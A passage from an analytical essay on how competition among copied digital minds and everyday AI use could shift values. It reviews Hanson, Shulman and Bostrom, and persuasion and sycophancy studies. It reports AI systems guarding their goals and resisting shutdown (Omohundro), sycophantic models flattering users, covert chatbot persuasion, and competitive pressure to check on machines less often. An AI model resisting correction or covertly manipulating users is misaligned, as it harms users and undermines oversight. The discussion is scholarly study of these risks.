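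Shulman and Bostrom, like Sauchelli, are wary of favoring humans just because they are human, but they suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to protect humans and the rules they live under. Many people would object to engineering a child's values in this way. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give an AI some preferences, so there may be no natural default to respect. This reasonably answers the objection that humans would be interfering with the AI, but not the objection that they would be rigging the vote. Humans would be mass-producing voters who support them, just as they feared digital minds would do by copying themselves.

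## Which values competition would favour

People who filled a population with friendly digital voters would at least be choosing its values. If nobody chose those values or limited copying, most minds would end up with the values of whichever minds had copied themselves most, and perhaps hardly anyone, human or digital, would have wanted that result.

Nick Bostrom made the pessimistic case in a 2004 essay, *The Future of Human Evolution*. He suggested that humor, love, games and art may have lasted because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. A mind that could edit itself could drop any trait that no longer gave it an advantage, and would then have more resources for growth than rivals that kept the trait. In one of his scenarios, uploads hand their mental work to efficient standard modules until a rich, complicated economy has no conscious people in it. Shulman (2010), in *Whole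 Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, treats this loss of happiness, humor and experience as one of the main dangers of brain emulation.

The argument applies only to traits that use more resources than they bring in. Play and friendship might be exceptions, because invention might depend on play and trust on friendship. Consciousness might also be inseparable from certain kinds of thinking, so that no mind could drop it and still do the same work in the same way.

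### Copied workers

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about being copied. An investor offers to lend her the money for a copy's hardware, and she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living on a lawyer's wages after the loan payments. She and her copies can keep accepting such offers until wages fall to the lowest level that any willing lawyer will take. This requires only a few willing lawyers, as long as there are too many of them to collude to keep wages up. Many other lawyers then lose their jobs, and copies of one person make up a large share of the profession.

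Hanson later gave Gizmodo a formula for the wage. It is the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for the work. If training a lawyer costs $1 million, each of 100 copies has to earn back $10,000, but each of a million copies has to earn back only $1. An upload who refused to be copied would have to earn back the whole $1 million.

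Hanson expects this competition to select for capable people who value life even when it is hard. The values of the few early uploads with the most extreme attitudes to work would soon dominate, and investors would speed this up by looking for such people. Ordinary human evolution is much slower. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group who averaged nine children per family for a century, but children take decades to raise and may reject their parents' values. A copied upload starts work as a trained adult with the original's values.

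Hanson expects lineages that copy themselves just for the sake of it to spread at first, then lose out to those that invest more carefully. He expects uploads to stop spending on "frills" that don't contribute enough to long-term productivity, though leisure could survive if it made them work better. Some people would refuse to make a copy that would probably run out of money and be shut down. Hanson expects them to lose out to people who see such an end as no worse than forgetting a drunken party. In his book *The Age of Em*, most uploads are temporary copies that exist for one short task.

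People who kept their old values wouldn't necessarily be poor. Hanson thinks humans who owned shares in the firms that lent to uploads could stop working and keep getting richer. Their descendants would be "a rich but marginalized lineage", with a shrinking share of both wealth and population.

Sotala and Valpola argue that tiny differences in skill could have an enormous effect on how many descendants a mind leaves. Today a top lawyer may have no children while a minimum-wage worker has three, so earning more doesn't mean leaving more descendants. But if one upload were 0.1 percent better than the next best, and willing to be copied without limit, every employer in the profession might choose it. In a large profession, this could give the upload a multimillionfold reproductive advantage.

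That is probably too extreme, because employers would have to measure a difference of 0.1 percent, and the same upload would have to be best at every job in the profession. But even if a dozen uploads shared the work, their values would spread with their skills. If the best contract lawyer loved opera and distrusted foreigners, so would a million copies, although neither trait helps in drafting contracts. Hanson thinks billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. Much would then depend on who those people were, which is one reason Shulman recommends choosing and testing the earliest emulations carefully.

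Hanson assumed that uploads would arrive before human-level AI. AI has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, so the first minds to compete in this way will probably be AIs. Shulman extended Hanson's argument to AIs in a 2010 seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. A company that wanted workers who don't object to being copied or deleted could try to train an AI not to object, instead of searching for a rare human volunteer.

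### Groups willing to be deleted

Shulman predicts that competition would favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could save a worker's state when she is freshest and most alert, start a copy from it for each short task, then delete the copy and reuse the hardware. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. A group could also put thousands of copies through different kinds of training, keep the best and delete the rest. Both methods involve deleting copies, which workers who cared about their own survival would try to escape.

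Some people already have views that would suit such a group. Someone who agrees with Parfit might see deletion as similar to losing a day's memories, if a similar copy carried on. A soldier who would die for her country once might do it a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life and commitments. Even an upload who cared only about her own future selves would have a reason to change what they care about. If she were about to become two people and cared equally about both, she would want them to care equally about each other.

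Deletion would also prevent value drift. Copies that had different experiences would gradually come to want different things, so the group would replace each one with a fresh copy of the same saved state before that happened. It could staff an army or civil service with identical loyalties. However, no copy would live long enough to discover that the group's values were mistaken.

Shulman illustrates the military advantage of superorganisms with two powers that could each destroy the other in a surprise attack, but would lose 90 percent of their own inhabitants when the victim retaliated. Ordinary people would regard that loss as a disaster, but a superorganism could rebuild its members from saved states, so it might attack. Countries that banned superorganisms could therefore come under pressure to allow them.

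In *Shulman On Superorgs*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that Shulman underestimates the difficulties of keeping values the same. Teams and firms share values more closely than nations do, and the parts of any large system tend to diverge as they adapt to local conditions. Workers who are constantly reset can't get better at their particular jobs, and there may be no easy way to combine what different copies have learned. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits more cheaply. For example, an upload could agree, before being copied, that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

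Hanson's alternative would still put pressure on minds that dread deletion, though he thinks the pressure would be much weaker than under a superorganism. He and Shulman mainly disagree about whether the winners would be devoted to a group or would just keep their contracts.

Sotala and Valpola think competition could also weaken the wish to remain a distinct person. They compare minds that share memories to bacteria, which take up useful genes from one another and have no genetic identity to protect. If coalescence made minds more productive, those willing to lose their identity would spread. In the extreme case, all minds would share nearly the same knowledge and differ only in their ultimate goals, so the competition would be between goals. Sotala and Valpola expect open-ended goals to beat specific ones. For example, a mind that only wants to replicate has more options than one that must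 also protect a particular landmark. They make an exception for goals that are easy to combine with others, because minds with such goals attract partners.

### How small differences add up

A small advantage in growth can produce a large gap if it lasts. Suppose two groups with different values start with equal shares of the world's resources. One group's resources grow by 2 percent in each period and the other's by 1 percent. After *n* periods, the first group has (1.02/1.01)^*n* times as much as the second.

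| Periods | Faster group compared with slower | Slower group's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 2.7 to 1 | 27% |
| 250 | 12 to 1 | 8% |
| 500 | 138 to 1 | 0.7% |

Reaching 138 to 1 takes five centuries if a period is a year, but less than ten years if it is a week. The slower group may still be thriving, since growth of 1 percent a period makes it 145 times its original size after 500 periods. But if the total amount of hardware were fixed and the shares changed in the same way, the slower group would shrink to about a seventieth of its original size.

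The calculation assumes that the gap in growth rates never closes, but a group with specific goals could close it by delaying its spending. Minds that wanted to protect a landmark could copy themselves as fast as any replicator and spend money on the landmark only when it was in danger. Leisure and friendship are much harder to postpone, because minds that always put them off would never have them. Competition may therefore disfavour values that need constant spending more than values that are merely specific.

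### Whether the human part slows a hybrid down

In June 2026 an OpenAI employee argued that the biological part of a human-machine hybrid would become a bottleneck. If a brain did 10 percent of a hybrid's work and a computer did the rest, the hybrid could work at most ten times as fast as a brain doing all the work, even if the computer were infinitely fast. If the brain did 1 percent, the limit would be a hundred times. A rival with no biological part wouldn't have this limit, so hybrids would be under pressure to give the brain less and less to do.

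The brain could still supply the goals, as Musk hopes, because stating a goal takes little time, but supervising the machine's work takes more. Suppose Nora's exocortex thinks a thousand times as fast as she does and pauses for her approval after every 24 hours of its own time. If she takes a minute to answer, it waits nearly 17 of its own hours, or about two-fifths of the total. A competitor that paused only once in every year of its own time would lose almost none. Competition could leave Nora's goals formally in place while making her fall behind if she often checked what the machine was doing about them.

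The opposing case is that people need to merge with AI to understand what is going on at all. The policy writer Dean Ball makes this argument in Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, from early 2024. He expects everyone to have the equivalent of a company of ten AI workers, then a hundred, then a thousand, and these systems may interact in ways people can't follow in detail. Ball thinks augmenting the brain is probably the only way to keep up. He compares it to writing, which made long chains of reasoning possible by letting people look back at their earlier thoughts. He focuses on devices that don't require surgery, such as earphones that might one day read brain signals.

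Ball also suggests that a hybrid could have an advantage over AI alone. Much of what people know is tacit: they can use it but can't write it down. A device that read their brain activity might make that knowledge available to an AI, which would be a good reason to keep the human for a while. But the AI could also learn what the human knows from recordings of that activity, and then the hybrid would lose its advantage.

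Understanding events doesn't require taking part in every decision, so Ball could be right even if the brain is a bottleneck. A person with a better grasp of the world could set better rules for much faster machines. But Ball admits that nobody knows whether these technologies would let people keep pace. He also hopes that anyone can opt out of merging, and doubts that market forces alone would make that possible.

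### Minds that guard their goals

Bostrom's argument supposes that minds would change themselves in whatever way gave them a competitive advantage. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives a reason to expect them to resist changes to their goals. A mind that can foresee the effects of changing its goals will judge the change by the goals it has now. If an arsonist persuaded a book-loving AI to adopt the goal of burning books, the AI would spend its future destroying the books it now cares about, so it has a reason to protect its utility function.

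*Preference stability* makes the same point with a story about Gandhi. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die and can see that it would lead him to kill them.

Omohundro mentions three exceptions. The first two are minds whose goals are about their own stored goals and minds short of storage space, and he thinks both are unlikely. The third is a mind in a conflict, which might give itself a real desire for revenge and show its rivals that it had. Rivals would then have reason to leave it alone, even if taking revenge would do it great harm. Competition could therefore favour minds that deliberately adopt a nastier value.

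Guarding one's goals also takes some ability. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects to Omohundro's claim that even a chess robot would resist being turned off, because a program that searches only through chess moves can't come up with tactics outside the game. That is fair for chess programs, but an upload could certainly think about its own future. *Preference stability* raises the more serious problem that less advanced minds may not know how to improve themselves without accidentally changing their goals.

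Small changes are harder to resist than large ones. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), Scott Alexander imagines that Gandhi can earn a million dollars by taking a pill that makes him 1 percent more murderous. If each version of Gandhi tolerates becoming up to 5 percent worse, the original plans to stop at 95 percent of his former self. But the 95 percent Gandhi is willing to go down to 90, and so on until he kills everyone he sees. Alexander suggests that Gandhi choose a stopping point in advance and bind himself to it. Nora's instructions to her surgeons would be a limit of this kind, though competitors who set no limit might keep benefiting from further changes.

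Some minds might also change their goals to make themselves easier to satisfy. Koene (2011), in *Embracing competitive developments*, predicts that some minds will learn to modify their own reward mechanisms to get more reward, and sees signs that humans have already begun to do so. But he thinks competition most strongly requires a consistent reward system aimed at survival. A mind that made itself content to do nothing would soon lose its hardware to a mind that still competed for it.

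Selection between groups would continue even if everyone guarded their goals perfectly. Gandhi can refuse every pill and still be vastly outnumbered by copies of someone who took them all. In the growth example, the slower group's share of the total values falls from half to less than 1 percent, although nobody in either group changes their mind.

### Stopping the competition

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. A world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong advantage for defenders could in principle prevent it. A defensive advantage would let a slow-growing group keep what it already had, though its share of the world would still shrink.

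Shulman thinks superorganisms could make coordination easier, despite the dangers. Two rival powers could send joint inspection teams, with copies from each side, to look for treaty violations. Resetting the inspectors regularly would stop them from using what they learned to plan an attack. Such teams could enforce limits on copying or protect a liberal constitution, but they could also maintain a permanent dictatorship.

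On a large enough scale, these arrangements would amount to what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Reducing Suffering's *The Future of Darwinism* quotes his view that one will "more likely than not" form eventually, though competition might continue inside it. Shulman expects emulations to want a singleton and thinks they would have to form it before spreading through space.

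The timing of a singleton matters because it would protect whatever values its founders had when it formed. If the two groups in the growth example agreed to freeze their shares after 100 periods, the slower one would keep 27 percent, compared with 0.7 percent if they waited until period 500. By then the faster group would also have little reason to agree.

### Whether drift is a loss

Someone might reply that values have always changed without anybody choosing the result. Assadi gives the rise of agriculture as an example of a change driven by competitive pressure rather than choice. Few people today wish their ancestors had prevented it, so perhaps we shouldn't try to bind our descendants either.

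But people today judge the past by values they inherited from it. The winners of almost any competition would probably approve of the result, so their approval is weak evidence that the result was good. Having human brains has also limited how far people's values could drift. Farmers and foragers had different ideas about property and obedience, but both could enjoy a joke and love their children. Minds that can edit themselves would not have this limit, and in Bostrom's unconscious economy there would be nobody left to approve or disapprove. The history of agriculture is therefore a much weaker reason to accept descendants who feel nothing than to tolerate descendants with strange opinions.

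### What evidence would help

Experiments on copied minds could test whether the traits people prize help minds compete. Researchers could give some copies less time for play and friendship, then compare their output with that of unchanged copies over several years. If the deprived copies became less inventive or less trustworthy, competition would tend to preserve play and friendship. Such experiments on conscious uploads would be hard to defend, so AI systems might have to be a rough substitute. These tests could not show whether a productive module was conscious.

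The disagreement between Shulman and Hanson is easier to measure. Investigators could compare teams of workers who are regularly reset with teams who keep learning and cooperate under contracts. Resetting will probably do best on short, repetitive tasks, so much depends on how common those tasks are in the economy. The important test of the bottleneck argument is to compare AI alone with AI working with a person, and to repeat the comparison as the AI improves. If the person's contribution shrank to nothing in one field after another, the tacit knowledge Ball describes would offer little protection.

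To test goal-guarding, researchers could offer an AI agent a series of small changes that each improved its performance and slightly altered its goals. Like Nora's surgeons, they would need to compare the final version with the first. If agents refused the changes, that would count against Bostrom's picture of minds that give up whatever doesn't help them compete, but it would not show that they could keep up with agents that accepted. That would depend on how much performance they lost by refusing, and on whether inspectors could catch anyone who copied themselves in secret.

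## What present AI use shows about influence in both directions

Nobody can run such tests on uploads or exocortices yet. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to AI models, and companies train those models partly on what people write and like. When Altman wrote that the merge had begun, he meant influence of roughly this kind. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that AI can change people's wording, opinions and moral judgments. These changes are easy to confuse. Someone can borrow a chatbot's phrases without agreeing with it, and a new fact can change someone's mind about a policy without changing what they care about.

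### Wording and opinions

AI models favor certain words, tones and rhetorical patterns, which end up in the text of people who write with them. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) is about how AI help may change readers' impressions of a writer and the writer's opinions. The writer's actual opinions could stay the same.

In an earlier experiment, the writers' views changed too. Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people whose AI assistant was biased toward one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and significantly more likely to say afterward that they held that opinion.

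*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. Some wrote alone, some got autocomplete suggestions that favored the tests, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, people who got the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to favoring the tests than people who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect. Even the people who accepted none of the suggestions, about 30 percent, moved toward favoring the tests.

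In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks in advance, then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions shifted toward the assistant's among people who wrote with it, but not among people who wrote alone. Nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted. Telling people about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, made no difference. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

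Open argument can have lasting effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them about a political issue. Talking with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect of talking remained a month later. The most persuasive strategy was to supply a lot of facts and evidence, although the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This suggests that much of the effect was on people's beliefs about the world, and their values may not have changed at all.

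These experiments all guarantee that the biased or persuasive exchange takes place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when it isn't guaranteed. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about as much as campaign advertisements typically move opinions of a candidate. Another group used a neutral chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. In a ballot question on a monthly payment of $1,500, the shifts in support would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points.

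The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately. But 40 percent of the first group never heard about basic income from their chatbot, and people whose conversations gave it more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded. Users rated the secretly persuasive chatbot slightly higher for "trying to persuade" them and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

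A chatbot might promote a value more easily than a policy. Basic income would be out of place in a conversation about holiday plans, but almost any advice about family, money or work assumes something about what matters.

### Moral judgments

People readily follow moral advice from AI. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five. Each person first read advice for or against pushing, from either ChatGPT or an unnamed "moral advisor".

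| Advice | Thought pushing was right when advised to push | Thought pushing was right when advised not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without reasons | 78% | 19% |

Neither the reasons nor the source made a statistically significant difference. Krügel and colleagues think people welcome any advice that gets them out of a dilemma. If so, the experiment shows how easily advice can sway people who are torn, but not that their values changed. The same may be true of *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), in which about a third of participants reversed their judgment of a trolley case after reading an AI's counterargument.

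*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing AI's influence on values. The 124 participants judged 20 moral dilemmas alone and, a week later, discussed them with one of two chatbots. One chatbot argued from moral rules, and the other from what would produce the most well-being overall. Lyu and colleagues scored respect for rules and concern for consequences separately. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in respect for rules and 0.98 in concern for consequences, both in the direction the chatbots had argued. Two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73.

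Each chatbot strengthened the outlook it argued for without measurably weakening the other. The participants seem to have taken on more of one outlook and kept the other, whereas Parfit expected opposing desires to weaken each other when two people fused.

The participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their answers. In a second experiment, the shifts carried over to people's views of social and political policies, which makes memory less likely to be the whole explanation.

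In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. They then discussed four of the acts with a persuasive chatbot and four with a neutral one. On a nine-point scale, the average immorality rating for acts the persuasive chatbot defended fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. For acts it condemned, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later, though only 26 people were in that comparison. Ratings of the acts people discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed.

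The persuasive chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people rate the same thing again. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. They also conclude that participants were unaware of the persuasion, because they rated the two chatbots as equally likable and convincing. That is weak evidence, since people can like someone they know is trying to persuade them.

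AI can also change how people treat each other without giving them new values. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than human advisers did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model that either flattered them or didn't. On seven-point scales, those with the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers higher, and The Transmitter reports that participants often described such models as "objective" or "fair". A model like this could have persuaded Ruth that her brother should apologize first, without changing her love for him.

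### How human values get into the models

AI models get their values from people in several stages. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, outline the usual method:

1. Developers train a model on an enormous amount of text, which teaches it how people describe and justify what they do.
2. People compare the model's answers. A second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers use its predictions to reward the first.
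3. Many developers also write a description of the character they want, sometimes called a constitution, and generate training examples from it.

A model's values come partly from people who publish a lot, partly from the raters, and partly from the company that wrote the constitution. Someone who never writes anything online has little influence on them. Raters also tend to reward what pleases them in the moment, which encourages flattery. Experiments on subliminal learning showed that a model trained on another model's output can also pick up preferences that nobody intended.

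*IssueBench* (2025) found that, on a subset of 20 political issues, every model tested was closer to the opinions of Democratic voters in the United States than to those of Republican voters. The full benchmark combines 3,916 templates for writing requests with 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, to make about 2.5 million prompts. Because the voter comparison covers opinions in only one country, it is weak evidence of how well the models represent the values of people elsewhere.

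### The lock-in hypothesis

If people learn from models and models learn from people, the same ideas could keep passing between them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could leave a whole population stuck with a false belief. In their mathematical model, one AI and a number of people try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the height of a mountain. Each person takes their own rough measurements and tells the AI their overall estimate. The AI combines these estimates and reports the result, and everyone updates their own estimate in response.

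The trouble is that people treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier estimates. They count the same evidence twice, report their new confidence to the AI, and then count it again. Whether this gets out of hand depends on three numbers: *N*, which counts the people and the AI together, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂. The first is how much the AI trusts each person's belief and the second is how much each person trusts the AI's, where 1 means taking the stated confidence at face value. The group is certain to miss the truth if

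(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the product is 1, so slightly more trust would be enough to lock in an error. If the weights stayed the same, lock-in would look almost inevitable for an AI with millions of users. If the AI instead divided a fixed amount of trust among its users, each person's weight would shrink as the number of users grew, and adding people would not bring the group closer to lock-in. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to shrink in large groups, and that fact-checking and abilities that AI doesn't learn from people could move the group back toward the truth.

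The mathematics also concerns a question with a right answer. Many value disagreements may not have one, and in those cases variety would be lost rather than accuracy.

Qiu and colleagues had a language model play 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority about topics such as population decline. The authority's views came from the group. On all four topics, opinions that started out divided gathered near one extreme. But the simulated people were told how much to trust the authority, and real people may be more stubborn.

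Evidence from real use is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analyzed 837,989 ChatGPT conversations from 167,062 people over about a year, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downward each of the three times a new version replaced an old one. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed toward less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

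Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain what caused the drops. Their measure also tracks the topics people bring up rather than their opinions, so two people who both ask about abortion add little variety to the data even if they disagree completely.

### Asking an AI what to value

Some people ask AI to make their value judgments for them. Sharma and colleagues used an AI system to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In the severe cases, users consistently left moral judgments to Claude, with statements such as "I only trust your ethical guidance". Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. At these rates, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include at least 10,000 severe cases.

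Milder cases are more common, especially in personal matters. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. Users gave risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual, so training on such ratings could make the problem worse.

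Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user's value judgments had clearly become distorted. They did find people who sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But regret is a poor way to detect a change of values, because someone whose values had changed would probably be happy with the message.

### Whether this is a merger

A person and a chatbot remain two agents, however much they influence each other. The person can end the conversation, and the chatbot continues with its other users. Their influence is also very unequal. A chatbot can change someone's opinion in nine minutes, but that person affects the model only if the company uses their data in its next round of training, and then only as one of millions. Some users in Sharma and colleagues' data called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions,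 but even they were obeying a separate agent.

People have always got many of their values from parents, friends, schools and the media, and nobody considers that a merging of minds. So far, the effects of AI look similar in size to some of these familiar human influences. ChatGPT's advice about the trolley problem swayed people about as much as a moral advisor's, and hidden persuasion worked about as well as an advertisement. Teng and colleagues say the influence of other people's opinions usually fades within about three days, while their chatbot's effect lasted two weeks, but they didn't test the two side by side. None of these experiments lasted more than a few months, whereas parents and schools influence people for years.

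The larger difference is that a popular model can push millions of people the same way, while friends disagree with one another and so push a person in different directions. A national broadcaster or school curriculum can also influence millions of people the same way, but anyone can watch the broadcast or read the textbook, whereas conversations with a chatbot are private. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could regularly ask chatbots the same questions and look for politicized changes in the answers.

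The strongest reason to think that ordinary AI use could come close to a merger is the argument that a mind can include things outside the body. Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark made this argument in *The Extended Mind* (1998), using the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes. Another visitor, Inga, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers say Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

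Otto's notebook meets four conditions. He relies on it constantly, he can get at the information easily, he trusts it automatically, and he accepted each entry when he wrote it down. Clark and Chalmers weren't sure the fourth was necessary. They thought the Internet would probably fail several of these conditions, except perhaps for someone unusually dependent on computers and unusually trusting.

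Many more people might now pass the first three tests with a chatbot on their phone. The fourth is harder to pass, because most of what a chatbot says is new to the user. If Nora had the chatbot store her own commitments and remind her of them, it would be much like Otto's notebook. If she asked it what was right and accepted whatever it said, she would be acting on values she had never considered, and the company that runs it could change them overnight. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. On their view, an update to a chatbot that Nora relied on this heavily might be a change to her own mind.

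Even so, a mind can be extended without merging with another. Otto's notebook has no goals, so it extends his mind without adding a second one. Clark and Chalmers think one member of a very close couple could likewise store some of the other's beliefs, but they would still be two people who could disagree or separate. An AI with its own goals would be more like the partner than the notebook. It would merge with its user only if their goals came to work as a single set, so that neither could act without the other.
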